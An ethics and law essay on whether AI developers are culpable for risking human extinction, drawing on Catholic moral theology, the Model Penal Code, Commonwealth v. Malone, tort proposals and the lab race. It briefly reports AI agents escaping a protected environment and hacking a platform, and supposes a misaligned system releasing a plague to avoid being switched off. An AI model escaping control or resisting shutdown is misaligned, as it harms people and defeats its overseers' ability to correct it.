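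He said that this can happen in two ways. A person may be doing something unlawful, which they should have avoided anyway, or they may be doing something lawful without enough care. A person who does something lawful with due care is not guilty, even if somebody dies. Aquinas discussed the case of Lamech, a descendant of Cain who, in a Jewish tradition, killed a man he had mistaken for a wild beast. Aquinas held Lamech guilty of homicide because he had not taken enough care.

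The laboratory's work is lawful, so its managers would be guilty if they had been careless. If a government made it illegal to release a system without certain tests, and the managers released one without them, they would also be guilty because the release was unlawful.

Weiss (2017) reads Aquinas more strictly, as forbidding anyone to foreseeably cause the death of innocent people, whether or not they intend it. That reading would make the laboratory's conduct much closer to that of the officer who burns a city. It is unclear how far to take it, though, since almost any dangerous trade will foreseeably kill someone eventually, and Aquinas excused people who followed a lawful trade with due care.

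Modern Catholic teaching has rules against both endangering people and killing them carelessly, set out in paragraph 2269 of the Holy See's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*. The first forbids "exposing someone to mortal danger without grave reason", and a person can break it even if nobody is hurt. Under the second, a death that nobody intended is not normally anyone's fault, but a person who causes one "without proportionate reasons" has still committed a grave offence. Under the same paragraph, people are guilty of indirect homicide if their greedy dealings lead to others' hunger and death, which would fit the landowners in Critch and Tsimerman's slow scenario better than it fits the laboratory.

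### The hunter and the shape in the bushes

Catholic moralists often discussed a hunter who sees something move in the bushes and cannot tell whether it is an animal or a person. They agreed that he must not shoot, because one must take the safer course when a life may be at stake.

Tauer (1984), in *The Tradition of Probabilism and the Moral Status of the Early Embryo*, places this rule in a long debate about acting in doubt. Theologians called probabilists held that if you are unsure whether a moral law forbids something, you may do it if there is a solid case that it is allowed, even if the case against is stronger. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Probabilism*, most of them thought that five or six learned and prudent theologians could make a case solid. But they did not allow this method when the doubt was about a fact and another person's life depended on it. The hunter may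 not shoot even if six learned men think the shape is a deer. Tauer quotes the moralist Henry Davis, who held that everyone has a right that others not risk killing them.

An AI developer could name more than six distinguished computer scientists who think the extinction risk is negligible. If the doubt were about whether a moral law applied, a probabilist might let the developer rely on them. But whether a system will escape and kill people is a question of fact. Tauer found that the moralists' examples of factual doubt all concerned things people can check by observation, such as whether a druggist's bottle contains poison or the next chamber of a revolver is loaded. People can also observe a system's behaviour, although in the worst case they would find out too late.

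The safer-course rule would forbid almost everything if we applied it everywhere. Bus drivers endanger pedestrians, and anyone who cooks for guests might poison them. The Church met a similar problem with doubts about moral law. In 1690 Pope Alexander VIII condemned the view that a person may not follow even the most probable opinion in favour of liberty. According to the encyclopedia article *Tutiorism*, theologians also came to reject a slightly milder view, because it would mean that God had placed "an intolerable burden on mankind".

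Some theologians doubted that the rule was absolute even for questions of fact. Tauer describes an argument by the Jesuit Thomas Wassmer, who pointed out that moralists let doctors stop heavily burdensome treatment for an unconscious patient with almost no chance of recovering, even though continuing would be safer because the patient might wake up.

Grisez, whose case against nuclear deterrence allowed no exceptions, was more flexible about risk. In *Living a Christian Life* he agreed that the hunter should assume the shape is a child. The hunter has a clear duty not to kill a child, and he can be sure of fulfilling it by not shooting. If he shoots anyway, he is at best halfhearted about that duty. But Grisez thought people need not take the safe course for one duty when doing so could keep them from fulfilling a more important one, as when firefighters risk their lives to rescue people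 from a burning building.

For dangers that come as side effects, Grisez proposed treating the risk itself as the side effect and asking whether there is a good enough reason to accept it. In his example, citizens and officials deciding whether to build a nuclear power plant should estimate the risk of a disastrous malfunction as accurately as they can, without ignoring it or rejecting the plant as if disaster were certain. They should then judge that risk by the same moral considerations that would rule out the plant if the disaster were sure to happen.

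AI developers would presumably rather resemble these officials than the hunter. Whether they do depends largely on how much more they could learn before deciding. A laboratory that could learn much more from another year of testing is like a hunter who could walk round the bush and look, while one that has run every useful test and is still unsure is more like the officials, who have to decide from an estimate. Even that laboratory has less evidence than the officials, because engineers know from experience how often pumps and valves fail, and nobody has comparable experience with AI systems far more capable than their makers.

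### Degrees of unintended killing

Under the American *Model Penal Code*, taking even a large risk is not reckless if the risk is justified. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes an example from the scholar responsible for the Code's draft. A surgeon who performs an operation that will very probably kill the patient is not reckless if he reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance.

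The reporter admitted that nobody can define an unjustifiable risk without begging the question. The jury has to consider how great the risk was, what the person was trying to do and what they knew, then decide whether to condemn them. He also defended punishing some negligence, even though a negligent person is unaware of the risk, because the prospect of punishment gives people another reason to think before they act.

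The seriousness of a homicide depends on the killer's state of mind. Under *MPC Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)*, a negligent killing is negligent homicide and a reckless one is usually manslaughter. But a reckless killing is murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life", which is the same grade of crime as killing on purpose. Anscombe similarly thought that some unintended killings are murder.

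Someone can also be guilty without hurting anybody. Under the New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the first degree*, it is a felony to recklessly create a grave risk of death to another person in circumstances that show a "depraved indifference to human life".

### A game with a revolver

The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946) shows how a person can murder a friend without meaning to kill him. James Malone, 17, was living with the family of William Long, 13. In February 1945, Long took a cartridge from his father's room for a revolver that Malone had got from his uncle's house. That evening, in a dairy store, Malone suggested they play "Russian poker", in which players put one cartridge in a five-chamber revolver, spin the cylinder, and take turns holding the gun to their own heads and pulling the trigger.

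Long said, "I don't care; go ahead." Malone held the gun against Long's side and pulled the trigger three times. The third pull fired the bullet, and Malone immediately said he was sorry. Long died two days later. The jury convicted Malone of second-degree murder, and the court sentenced him to five to ten years in prison.

On appeal, Malone's lawyer argued that the killing was at most involuntary manslaughter. Chief Justice Maxey accepted that Malone had not intended to kill his friend, but upheld the conviction. He held that a person shows malice by intentionally doing "an uncalled-for act in callous disregard of its likely harmful effects on others", and that Malone's lack of motive did not matter.

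Maxey also criticised the trial judge for telling the jury that nobody can be guilty if a death was accidental. If Malone had carelessly knocked Long off his stool and the fall had killed him, both the act and the death would have been accidents. But Malone pulled the trigger on purpose, and only the death was unintended. If an AI laboratory's system escapes because an engineer misconfigured a server, that is more like the fall from the stool. Managers who deliberately release a system, however, cannot defend themselves just by saying that the disaster was an accident.

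The court's reasons for convicting Malone concern probability, awareness and lack of justification, and an accuser would have to establish something similar about the laboratory.

Maxey put the chance of death at "at least sixty per cent", presumably because Malone had tried three of the five chambers, but he did not say that a smaller chance would have been acceptable. Suppose Malone had used a revolver with a hundred chambers and pulled the trigger once. Most of us would still think that a 1 per cent chance of killing his friend was far too high for a game. If a 1 per cent chance of killing one boy is a substantial risk, a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people surely is too. The same would not be true of a one in a billion chance, and people disagree about where between such figures the risk from AI lies.

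Malone knew that the gun contained a cartridge, but he testified that he had loaded the chamber next to the one that would fire and did not expect the gun to go off. Maxey mentioned this testimony without discussing whether Malone sincerely believed he was safe. That question is important for AI because a developer might sincerely hold a similar belief.

The analogy is weakest on justification. Malone was playing a game, but the laboratory is trying to find cures, and its managers would say they are more like the surgeon. The surgeon's risk, however, is justified because the patient has no safer option. If the laboratory could get the same cures with less danger by waiting two years, the extra danger is unjustified, even if there is a good reason to accept the rest. The surgeon's patient has also normally agreed to the operation. Even Long told Malone to go ahead, although a 13-year-old's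 agreement counts for little, whereas most of the people an AI system might kill have not been asked.

A prosecutor might therefore be able to argue that the managers were reckless, but would find it much harder to show that they were murderers. New York State courts tell juries that creating even the gravest risk of death does not prove depraved indifference, which requires that the person not care whether serious harm results. The managers probably do care, since they employ people to make the system safer and would die along with everyone else if it escaped. They may still have been reckless if they took too little care, just as a drunk driver can be reckless while loving the children in the back seat.

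### Three chief executives

In a hypothetical case, three chief executives release equally dangerous systems after equally poor tests. One is worried about the danger, one is confident that the system is safe and one has avoided finding out.

The worried executive thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the system will kill everyone, but releases it because the company needs the revenue. This is the clearest case of recklessness, because the executive knows about the risk and has no good reason for taking it.

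The confident executive has heard the warnings and sincerely thinks they are nonsense. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a mistake is a defence if it means the person lacked the state of mind the crime requires. So the confident executive is not reckless, though they may be negligent if a reasonable person would have seen the danger. This can seem unfair, because both executives have endangered the same people, and the worried one may face a more serious charge for having understood the problem better. The rule might also discourage executives from thinking about the danger, or at least from writing down what they think.

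Aquinas would not have excused the executive just for being confident. Lamech was equally sure that he was killing an animal, and he was still guilty because he should have looked more carefully. So it matters how the executive became confident. An executive who had asked the best critics to look for faults, and had good answers to what they found, might be mistaken without being to blame, but one who sincerely believed the same thing after dismissing the critics because they were bad for the share price would be to blame.

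The third executive is wilfully ignorant: they suspect that a test would show the system to be dangerous, and cancel it to avoid finding out. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person counts as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they actually believe that it is false. For example, an executive who is told that the system has very probably copied itself to an outside computer cannot avoid being treated as knowing this by refusing to read the engineers' report. A charge of recklessness does not require this rule, because someone who cancels a test for fear of the result is already aware of a risk. The third executive is at least as blameworthy as the worried one, and has also given up a chance to make the system safer.

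It is harder to judge an executive who arranged years ago not to be told bad news, and who now honestly does not know that anything is wrong. *Intoxication, Recklessness, and Negligence* (2012) describes a legal principle under which people who are negligent because they chose to get drunk are treated as if they were reckless, even though they were unaware of the risk at the time. One could treat an executive who chose to be uninformed the same way. The comparison seems fair if the executive knew what kind of news the arrangement would keep out, but a court would need a further reason to extend a rule about alcohol to company management.

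### Taking the charge to court

In *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) accuses AI companies of failing to control a product they know to be dangerous. He argues that existing laws cover any damage it causes, so prosecutors could already act.

Prosecutors would find those laws much easier to use after a disaster than before one, but if an AI system killed everyone, there would be no court to try the case. Before a disaster, they would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular release created a grave risk of death, while well-qualified experts testified for the defence that it did not. Prosecutors who charge a driver with endangering children outside a school can point to many children whom speeding drivers have killed, but no AI system has ever wiped out a population.

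People who want legal action have therefore concentrated on harms that AI has already done. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reported their claim that the companies are knowingly building technology that could be catastrophic for humanity, which is close to an accusation of recklessness. But it is a civil suit under California's unfair competition law. The plaintiffs want the court to halt further development, as LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported, not to punish anyone.

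Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with incidents from earlier that year. In July, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked into another company's online platform. OpenAI did not find out until days later. The complaint also lists unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents help to show that the companies cannot fully control their systems. But to infer a danger of extinction from them, a judge would have to accept that incidents like a false police report are a sign of something far worse to come.

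An order to stop would at least come before the disaster, and new laws could too. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, but that liability would again follow the harm. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligent AI, with up to 20 years in prison for developers who go ahead. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs* compared this to the penalty for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Under such a ban, prosecutors would not need to prove recklessness, because building the system would itself be the crime. By Aquinas's account, a developer who broke a just ban would also be guilty of any deaths that followed, however careful the work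 had been.

### Paying for a disaster that did not happen

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants companies to pay for the risk of extinction before a catastrophe happens. Ordinary damages compensate victims afterwards. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be possible. After extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Even if a system killed only a million people, the damages would bankrupt the company, so it would have no financial reason to care whether one million or ten million people died.

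Weil's solution is to use punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, in cases that came close to catastrophe. In Daniel Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil imagines a system that does limited harm but had one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one in a million of wiping out humanity. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second, with eight billion people alive, to 8,000. Filan mentions that American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million. At that value, the company would owe about $81 billion for the deaths it risked, in addition to compensation for the harm it did.

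That sum would be right only if the company were sure to have one such accident. If there were a one in ten chance of an accident that led to a lawsuit, the award would have to be ten times as large to deter the company equally. Weil told Filan that insurance policies now tend to cover no more than around $10 billion, so even the smaller award would be hard to collect. Weil does not think juries need to calculate the risk exactly, as long as they do not consistently set it too high or too low. But when experts disagree about the risk of extinction by a factor of a thousand or more, it is hard to know what an unbiased jury would decide.

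The proposal also depends on warning signs. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil admits that it would not work well for dangers that are unlikely to produce smaller accidents first. A misaligned system that behaved perfectly until it could take control would be one example. He also says that courts could not sensibly make a leading laboratory pay for the harm its rivals cause when its progress pushes them to hurry.

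American courts can generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so someone seeking them from a laboratory would still have to show that it was at least reckless. Weil would prefer strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares this to the law on keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. The advantage is that nobody has to prove what the managers were thinking. But a careful blaster who has to pay for a broken window has not necessarily done anything wrong, so holding a laboratory strictly liable does not express the moral charge that it was reckless.

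Weil hopes that a company facing these costs would delay a risky system, perhaps for six months, until researchers had better tools for understanding it. The law would then achieve what the moralists wanted. But a company that was rich enough might decide that the profits were worth the damages. The hunter may not fire into the bushes just because he can afford to compensate the family, and a laboratory that takes an unjustified risk with other people's lives wrongs them even if it can pay.

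### If nothing goes wrong

If Malone had stopped after pulling the trigger twice, Long would have lived. Yet Malone would have made much the same choice, with the same beliefs and the same disregard for his friend. The *Model Penal Code* treats a reckless killing that shows extreme indifference to human life as murder. The Connecticut General Statutes' *Reckless endangerment in the first degree* (2016) treats conduct showing the same indifference as only a misdemeanor if nobody is injured.

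Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made it famous in 1976, and Nagel's examples included a drunk driver who swerves onto the pavement. If there are no pedestrians, the driver has been lucky. It seems unfair to judge one driver a worse person than another only because somebody was walking past.

Grisez said something similar about a government that had resolved to destroy cities if attacked. The managers of a reckless laboratory have likewise made their decision by the time they release the system, and it is the same decision whether the system turns out to be harmless or kills everyone.

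Still, it is hard to believe that results make no difference. If Long had lived, Malone would not have had to face Long's parents as the person who had killed their son. Perhaps the best answer is that luck changes what people have to answer for but not how badly they behaved. A drunk driver who kills someone owes the victim's family things he would not have owed them if he had got home safely, but he should be equally ashamed of having driven drunk in either case.

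If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to blame its developers, so we can only blame developers for risking extinction before it happens. If taking such a risk were wrong only when it ended in deaths, we could never hold anyone responsible in time. The Catechism's rule against exposing people to mortal danger and Davis's claim that people have a right not to be put at risk both avoid this problem, because they apply as soon as someone creates the danger.

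Safe releases are some evidence that the risk was lower than critics feared, so a laboratory can fairly cite its record in its defence, but that record does not rule out serious danger. If a laboratory released ten systems, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, there would still be about a 35 per cent chance that none of them did.

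## Who is responsible when the harm comes through a race or through the machine?

A charge of recklessness requires a person who took the risk. In an AI catastrophe that person may be hard to find, because several companies may have raised the danger together and a machine may have done the killing. Some people therefore think the main wrong is the race itself, which no single person chose. An objection is that blaming the race excuses everyone in it.

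### Sorting disasters by who is accountable

In *TASRA* (2023), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell sort large-scale risks from AI into six types, according to whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act as one, and whether they intend the harm. Criminals may use AI as a weapon, and so may states. Makers may knowingly let their product do widespread harm for profit or influence, which Critch and Russell call willful indifference. A system may turn out worse than its makers expected, or have a far bigger effect than they expected, as when a prototype leaks from a laboratory. In the sixth type, diffusion of responsibility, so many people build and use the technology that nobody is uniquely accountable for it.

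One of their stories about diffusion resembles the case of the landowners who replace crops with solar panels. Companies hand over management to AI because it is profitable, and the automated companies increasingly trade with one another. Nobody is in charge of the whole system, and the machines gradually use up the farmland and water that people need to survive.

The race between AI laboratories fits more than one of these types. Responsibility is diffuse across the industry as a whole, but a company whose leaders know the danger and carry on for the revenue seems to show willful indifference. A company under criticism will prefer to talk about the whole industry, but a person can be indifferent even as one of many contributors.

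### Five laboratories

Suppose five laboratories are each developing a powerful system, and each adds two percentage points to the chance that AI will kill everyone, for a total of 10 per cent. A critic asks the head of one laboratory to stop. The head replies that the chance would still be 8 per cent, so her withdrawal would hardly matter. The other four heads say the same. All five carry on, although each thinks a 10 per cent chance is intolerable.

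Her reply makes a reduction of two percentage points look small by comparing it with the total risk of ten. Two per cent of eight billion people is 160 million, so by stopping she would save, on average, nearly as many people as live in Bangladesh. A doctor who can save only one of five patients would still treat that patient, even though the other four will die. And if it would be wrong for her to impose a 2 per cent risk as the only developer, it is still wrong when four others do the same.

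She could reply instead that the critic has the numbers wrong. If she closes, her researchers and customers may move to the other four laboratories, which would then add two and a half points each, and the danger would stay at 10 per cent. If they all move to the least careful laboratory, the danger might rise to 11 per cent. But the others may be hurrying partly because of her. If her withdrawal let each of them test for longer and cut its contribution to one and a half points, the danger would fall to 6 per cent, and stopping would reduce it by twice as much as the critic claimed.

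So the strength of her defence depends on what the others would do. She knows the industry well, but she also stands to gain a lot from one answer to that question.

### "If I do not, someone worse will"

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such defences in a 1975 paper, which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). His main example was a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will do it if he does not. Glover pointed out that a hired killer could say the same, since someone else will always take that job too. Few of us would accept this defence from the killer, but Glover thought it was very hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

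Glover separately addressed the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's dinner. A week later they return with moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, each of which holds a hundred beans. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed no one, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, a person whose contribution is too small to notice is still responsible for a fraction of the total. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes, calls this the Principle of Divisibility.

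The head of the laboratory can hardly call her two percentage points of risk negligible, but her customers might say that of their own contributions. If ten million subscribers pay for her laboratory's work and we divide its 160 million expected deaths equally among them, each is responsible for 16, which sounds absurd. Much of the absurdity comes from leaving out the managers, who decided how to spend the money. Most subscribers also don't know they are paying for anything dangerous. Still, a subscriber who believed the figures could not say that one subscription was too small to count.

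Glover did not apply the principle to elections, where a vote that leaves the winner unchanged has no effect on the result. Extinction is also all or nothing, but the chance of it rises by degrees, and nobody knows beforehand which laboratory's system will be lethal, if any is. Glover thought the case for voting is stronger when the result is less certain.

For cases where somebody else really would take the job, Glover looked for an answer in the side effects. The scientist who refuses could do something useful instead, which his replacement might never have done. His refusal may lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues who respect him. If he takes the job intending to hinder it by working slowly, the habit of deceit may spread to the rest of his life. Glover also described spirals, in which the number of people doing something affects how many do it next, as in a run on a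 currency. The race between laboratories is a spiral, because each company's hurry gives the others a reason to hurry. A public withdrawal might start a spiral in the other direction.

Glover admitted that side effects do not always defeat the argument. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospect of work might have a good case for taking the job.

The strict nuclear moralists hold that the argument can never excuse intended killing, and so cannot excuse the hired killer. A laboratory that only risks killing people may use the argument, if it is true, as part of a proportionate reason for taking that risk.

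This belief is a problem because many people can hold it at once. OpenAI began in 2015 partly because its founders did not trust Google to develop AI without a counterweight. In 2021 a group who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, with safety as its stated purpose. Each group may have been sincere, and even right about its rivals, but together they increased the number of leading developers from one to three.

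### Comparing the nuclear arms race

Glover also considered the question "What if everyone did that?" He thought it a poor guide when it makes us ignore what other people will do. For example, a state in a nuclear balance of terror might conclude that it should disarm because the world would be better if every state did, but it might be annihilated if it disarmed alone. Glover called such conduct noble but said it gives up judging acts by their consequences. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez would have accepted that description, because they wanted the West to disarm whatever the Soviet Union did.

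An AI laboratory that drops out of the race risks much less than a country that disarms alone. It loses money and influence, but nobody will invade it, and its staff are in no more danger than anyone else. It therefore cannot plead self-defence as a state can, unless it claims to be protecting its country from a foreign rival.

The prize is also different, because a nuclear power that gets ahead has weapons it can control, whereas a company that is first to build a superintelligence it cannot control gains nothing. If two companies both believed this was the likely result, each would be glad to wait as long as it could be sure the other was waiting. They would need a reliable way to check on each other. But a company that thinks only its rival's system is dangerous still wants to win.

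Yoshua Bengio has asked for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). In an open letter that October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he recalled that the United States offered in 1946 to put the atomic bomb under international control, and that the plan failed within a year, "undone by a race that neither side would step out of first". Bengio rejects the arguments that America must get ahead of China and that each company must get ahead of the others, because he thinks none of these countries or companies is ready to build AI safely. That is a good answer if they are all about equally unready, but if one would impose a 2 per cent risk and another 5 per cent, it still matters which of them wins the race.

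Companies that wanted to stop together might find it difficult because, as Benton (2026) notes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, agreeing to restrain themselves could currently expose them to antitrust liability. Legislators who could remove this obstacle and fail to do so share responsibility for what follows. Legislation also offers a way to test whether a company is really trapped in the race, because a trapped company should welcome a law that binds its rivals too. If a company calls for such a law in speeches but pays lobbyists to defeat it, it prefers to race.

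The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the American atomic bomb project because he feared Hitler would get the bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up their project, and he left Los Alamos. Hardly any of his colleagues followed him, although many had joined for the same reason. "Someone worse will do it" is a defence only while someone worse can, and people who have built their careers on the work may be slow to notice when that stops being true.

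### Structures of sin

Pope John Paul II called situations of this kind "structures of sin". In *Sollicitudo Rei Socialis* (1987), written during the Cold War, he argued that a world divided into rival blocs was bound to be subject to them, and that the desire for profit and the thirst for power were especially typical of the attitudes behind them. Once people have built such a structure, it grows stronger and leads others into further wrong. An engineer who joins an AI company at 23 did not start the race, but her bonus, her deadlines and her friends' good opinion soon all depend on speed.

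John Paul foresaw that people would use the idea as an excuse. He insisted that these structures are "rooted in personal sin" and always linked to the acts of particular people, who introduce them, strengthen them and make them hard to remove. In *Reconciliatio et Paenitentia* (1984) he had already objected to using "social sin" to blame the system and hardly anyone in it. A structure cannot do wrong, because it does not choose anything. He held responsible the people who cause or exploit an evil, those who could limit it but fail to out of laziness, fear or indifference, and those who take refuge in "the supposed impossibility of changing the world".

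This is a good answer to the objection that blaming the race excuses everyone. In the AI race, the guilty might include an executive who cuts a test to meet a launch date, an investor who threatens to replace any executive who doesn't, and a minister who shelves a safety bill because other countries have none. The structure of the race explains how their separate wrongs combine. It may reduce the guilt of someone under heavy pressure, such as a junior employee who would lose her visa if she resigned, but the people who applied the pressure remain guilty.

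John Paul may have been too sure that there is always a culprit. Suppose all five laboratory heads would gladly stop if the others did, and have said so, but none can check whether the others have stopped. Each is also right to think that stopping alone would make things worse. The danger could then stay at 10 per cent without anyone now acting badly. We might find a personal wrong in the earlier decisions that started the race, or we might have to call the situation a tragedy. But the five could justifiably claim to be in this position only if they had tried to find a way to check on one another.

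In paragraph 79 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV takes up his predecessor's idea and says that injustice also comes from systems that "produce inequality almost automatically". He is writing about poverty and exclusion, so applying the passage to human extinction extends it beyond his subject, but competition can also produce danger almost automatically.

In paragraph 105, on AI, Leo demands that responsibility be clear "at every stage", from the people who design a system to those who rely on it for decisions. He notes that this is difficult when nobody can see how a system reached its result. He therefore wants people to be able to identify who must account for a decision, justify it, monitor it and put right any harm. After an extinction that would be too late, so each of the five laboratories might have to name a person who approves its two points of risk and explains in public beforehand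 why they are worth taking.

### Working for an AI company

Most of the people who build dangerous AI systems do not decide when to release them. In paragraph 209, Leo addresses everyone involved in research, including scientists, investors and politicians. He warns that people who look only at their own sector may persuade themselves that their work is morally neutral, and so risk cooperating, "perhaps unknowingly", with projects that fuel violence and domination. The paragraph comes from a chapter about war and power, but it fits AI engineers well. An engineer who makes training a tenth cheaper may think of it as a purely technical improvement, even though it brings the next system closer.

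Catholic moralists distinguish two kinds of cooperation in another person's wrongdoing. Cooperation is formal if the helper shares the wrongdoer's aim, and material if not. Formal cooperation is always wrong, but material cooperation can be permissible if the helper has a proportionate reason. That reason must be stronger the graver the wrong, the more closely the help is connected to it, and the more the wrongdoer depends on the help.

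The moralists' usual examples involve a burglar or a murderer, who has a bad aim that the helper can share or reject. Nobody at an AI company aims at extinction. If the company does wrong, it does so by taking an unjustified risk, so a formal cooperator would be someone who joins in the decision to take it. An engineer who urges the managers to drop a safety test so that the launch can go ahead cooperates formally, even though she hopes everyone will survive. A colleague who argues against her, loses, and then switches off the test on orders cooperates only materially, but he is helping with the wrongful act itself, which many moralists would condemn almost as firmly. The electrician who maintains the building is much further removed from that act.

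Jacob Coxon was a 27-year-old researcher in pretraining, the stage at which a model is trained on vast amounts of data. The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026) reported that he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in search of more caution. In September 2026 he resigned and left the industry. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and said that researchers who see the dangers carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

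Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would come later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". In the moralists' terms, he was withdrawing his help from the race before it led to the wrong he expected. That is easier to defend than waiting, because a researcher who stays until the company cuts corners may already have given it everything it needed to do so.

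Glover thought a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal, but that most people attract no such interest. Hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of Coxon, yet the post announcing his decision had more than 115 million views within about a day. He could not have counted on this, and the next ten researchers to resign may get no attention. But his case makes it harder for an employee to be sure that leaving would change nothing.

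### Leaving or staying

In his open letter, Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He said he was not judging those who stayed, and admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to continue his own work. He thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who accept that the race is happening and just try to make their own part of it as safe as they can. In paragraph 212, Leo calls a similar state of mind "a polite form of resignation, often disguised as realism".

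Bengio runs LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safe AI and wants to recruit such people. This gives him an interest in the matter, but it also answers Glover's question about what else a researcher could usefully do. His claim that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable" is stronger than he needs, since someone can reject it and still think the present risk is far too high. It also goes further than most of the moralists did.

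Bengio granted that there are "real reasons to continue", especially the information and resources that people inside the companies have. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's resignation by agreeing about the danger. Stanciuc reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, which he believed was trying its best.

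The argument for staying is strongest for people like Hubinger. Suppose that the safety staff at one of the five laboratories keep its contribution to extinction risk down to two percentage points, and that it would be three without them. If they all resigned and nothing else changed, expected deaths would rise by 80 million. It would be strange to accuse them of cooperating in a danger that they are reducing.

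Safety researchers make a release safer if the laboratory would have released its system on the same day without them, but if it would have waited because it had no answer to its critics, their work allows the release to go ahead. A safety researcher therefore needs to know whether the company has ever delayed anything because of the team's findings, and whether it would do so again even if the delay did it serious harm. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks. An employee who had relied on that pledge would need some other assurance.

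*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) shows that a person can agree with much of what the critics say and still join an AI company. Joe Carlsmith took a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He thinks that the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race even if its competitors do not. A reader replied by quoting Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, who said that in an unclear case he would ask what a pause could achieve, since other companies and governments might take the danger seriously and follow, or might laugh and carry on.

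If staying is justified only under certain conditions, the employee has to be able to tell when those conditions no longer hold, and money makes this harder. Carlsmith decided to accept shares in the company for the time being, but acknowledged that they could bias decisions about safety, especially a decision to drop out. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. Neither choice proves who was right about the danger, but a moralist would be suspicious if someone who found a proportionate reason to stay also stood to gain millions of dollars by staying. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, seemed to recognise this problem at the launch of the encyclical, where he asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend" (Angelus News, 2026).

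Benton took a middle course by leaving Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. He described former colleagues who felt they could either stop and let less conscientious people replace them, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. An outside evaluator avoids some of that dilemma, but can check only what the companies agree or are forced to show.

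### When the machine means to kill

Suppose a misaligned system escapes from its laboratory and releases a plague to stop people from switching it off. The laboratory's managers never wanted this and would have prevented it if they could. They might say that the machine is the killer, and that its decision came between their conduct and the deaths.

Courts sometimes accept this kind of argument. In *R v Kennedy* (2007) the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for someone who then injected himself and died. The dead man was an informed adult who had chosen freely, so in law the supplier had not caused his death.

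The argument fails if whoever comes in between is not responsible for their actions. In an English case of 1840, Catherine Michael gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum and told her it was medicine for Michael's baby. The nurse did not think the baby needed it and left it on the mantelpiece. Her five-year-old son found the bottle and gave the baby a fatal dose. Michael had not planned for the boy to do it, but the judges upheld her conviction for murder because a five-year-old's act could not relieve her of blame. Under the *Model Penal Code*, people are similarly accountable for what they cause "an innocent or irresponsible person" to do, provided they themselves have the state of mind that the crime requires.

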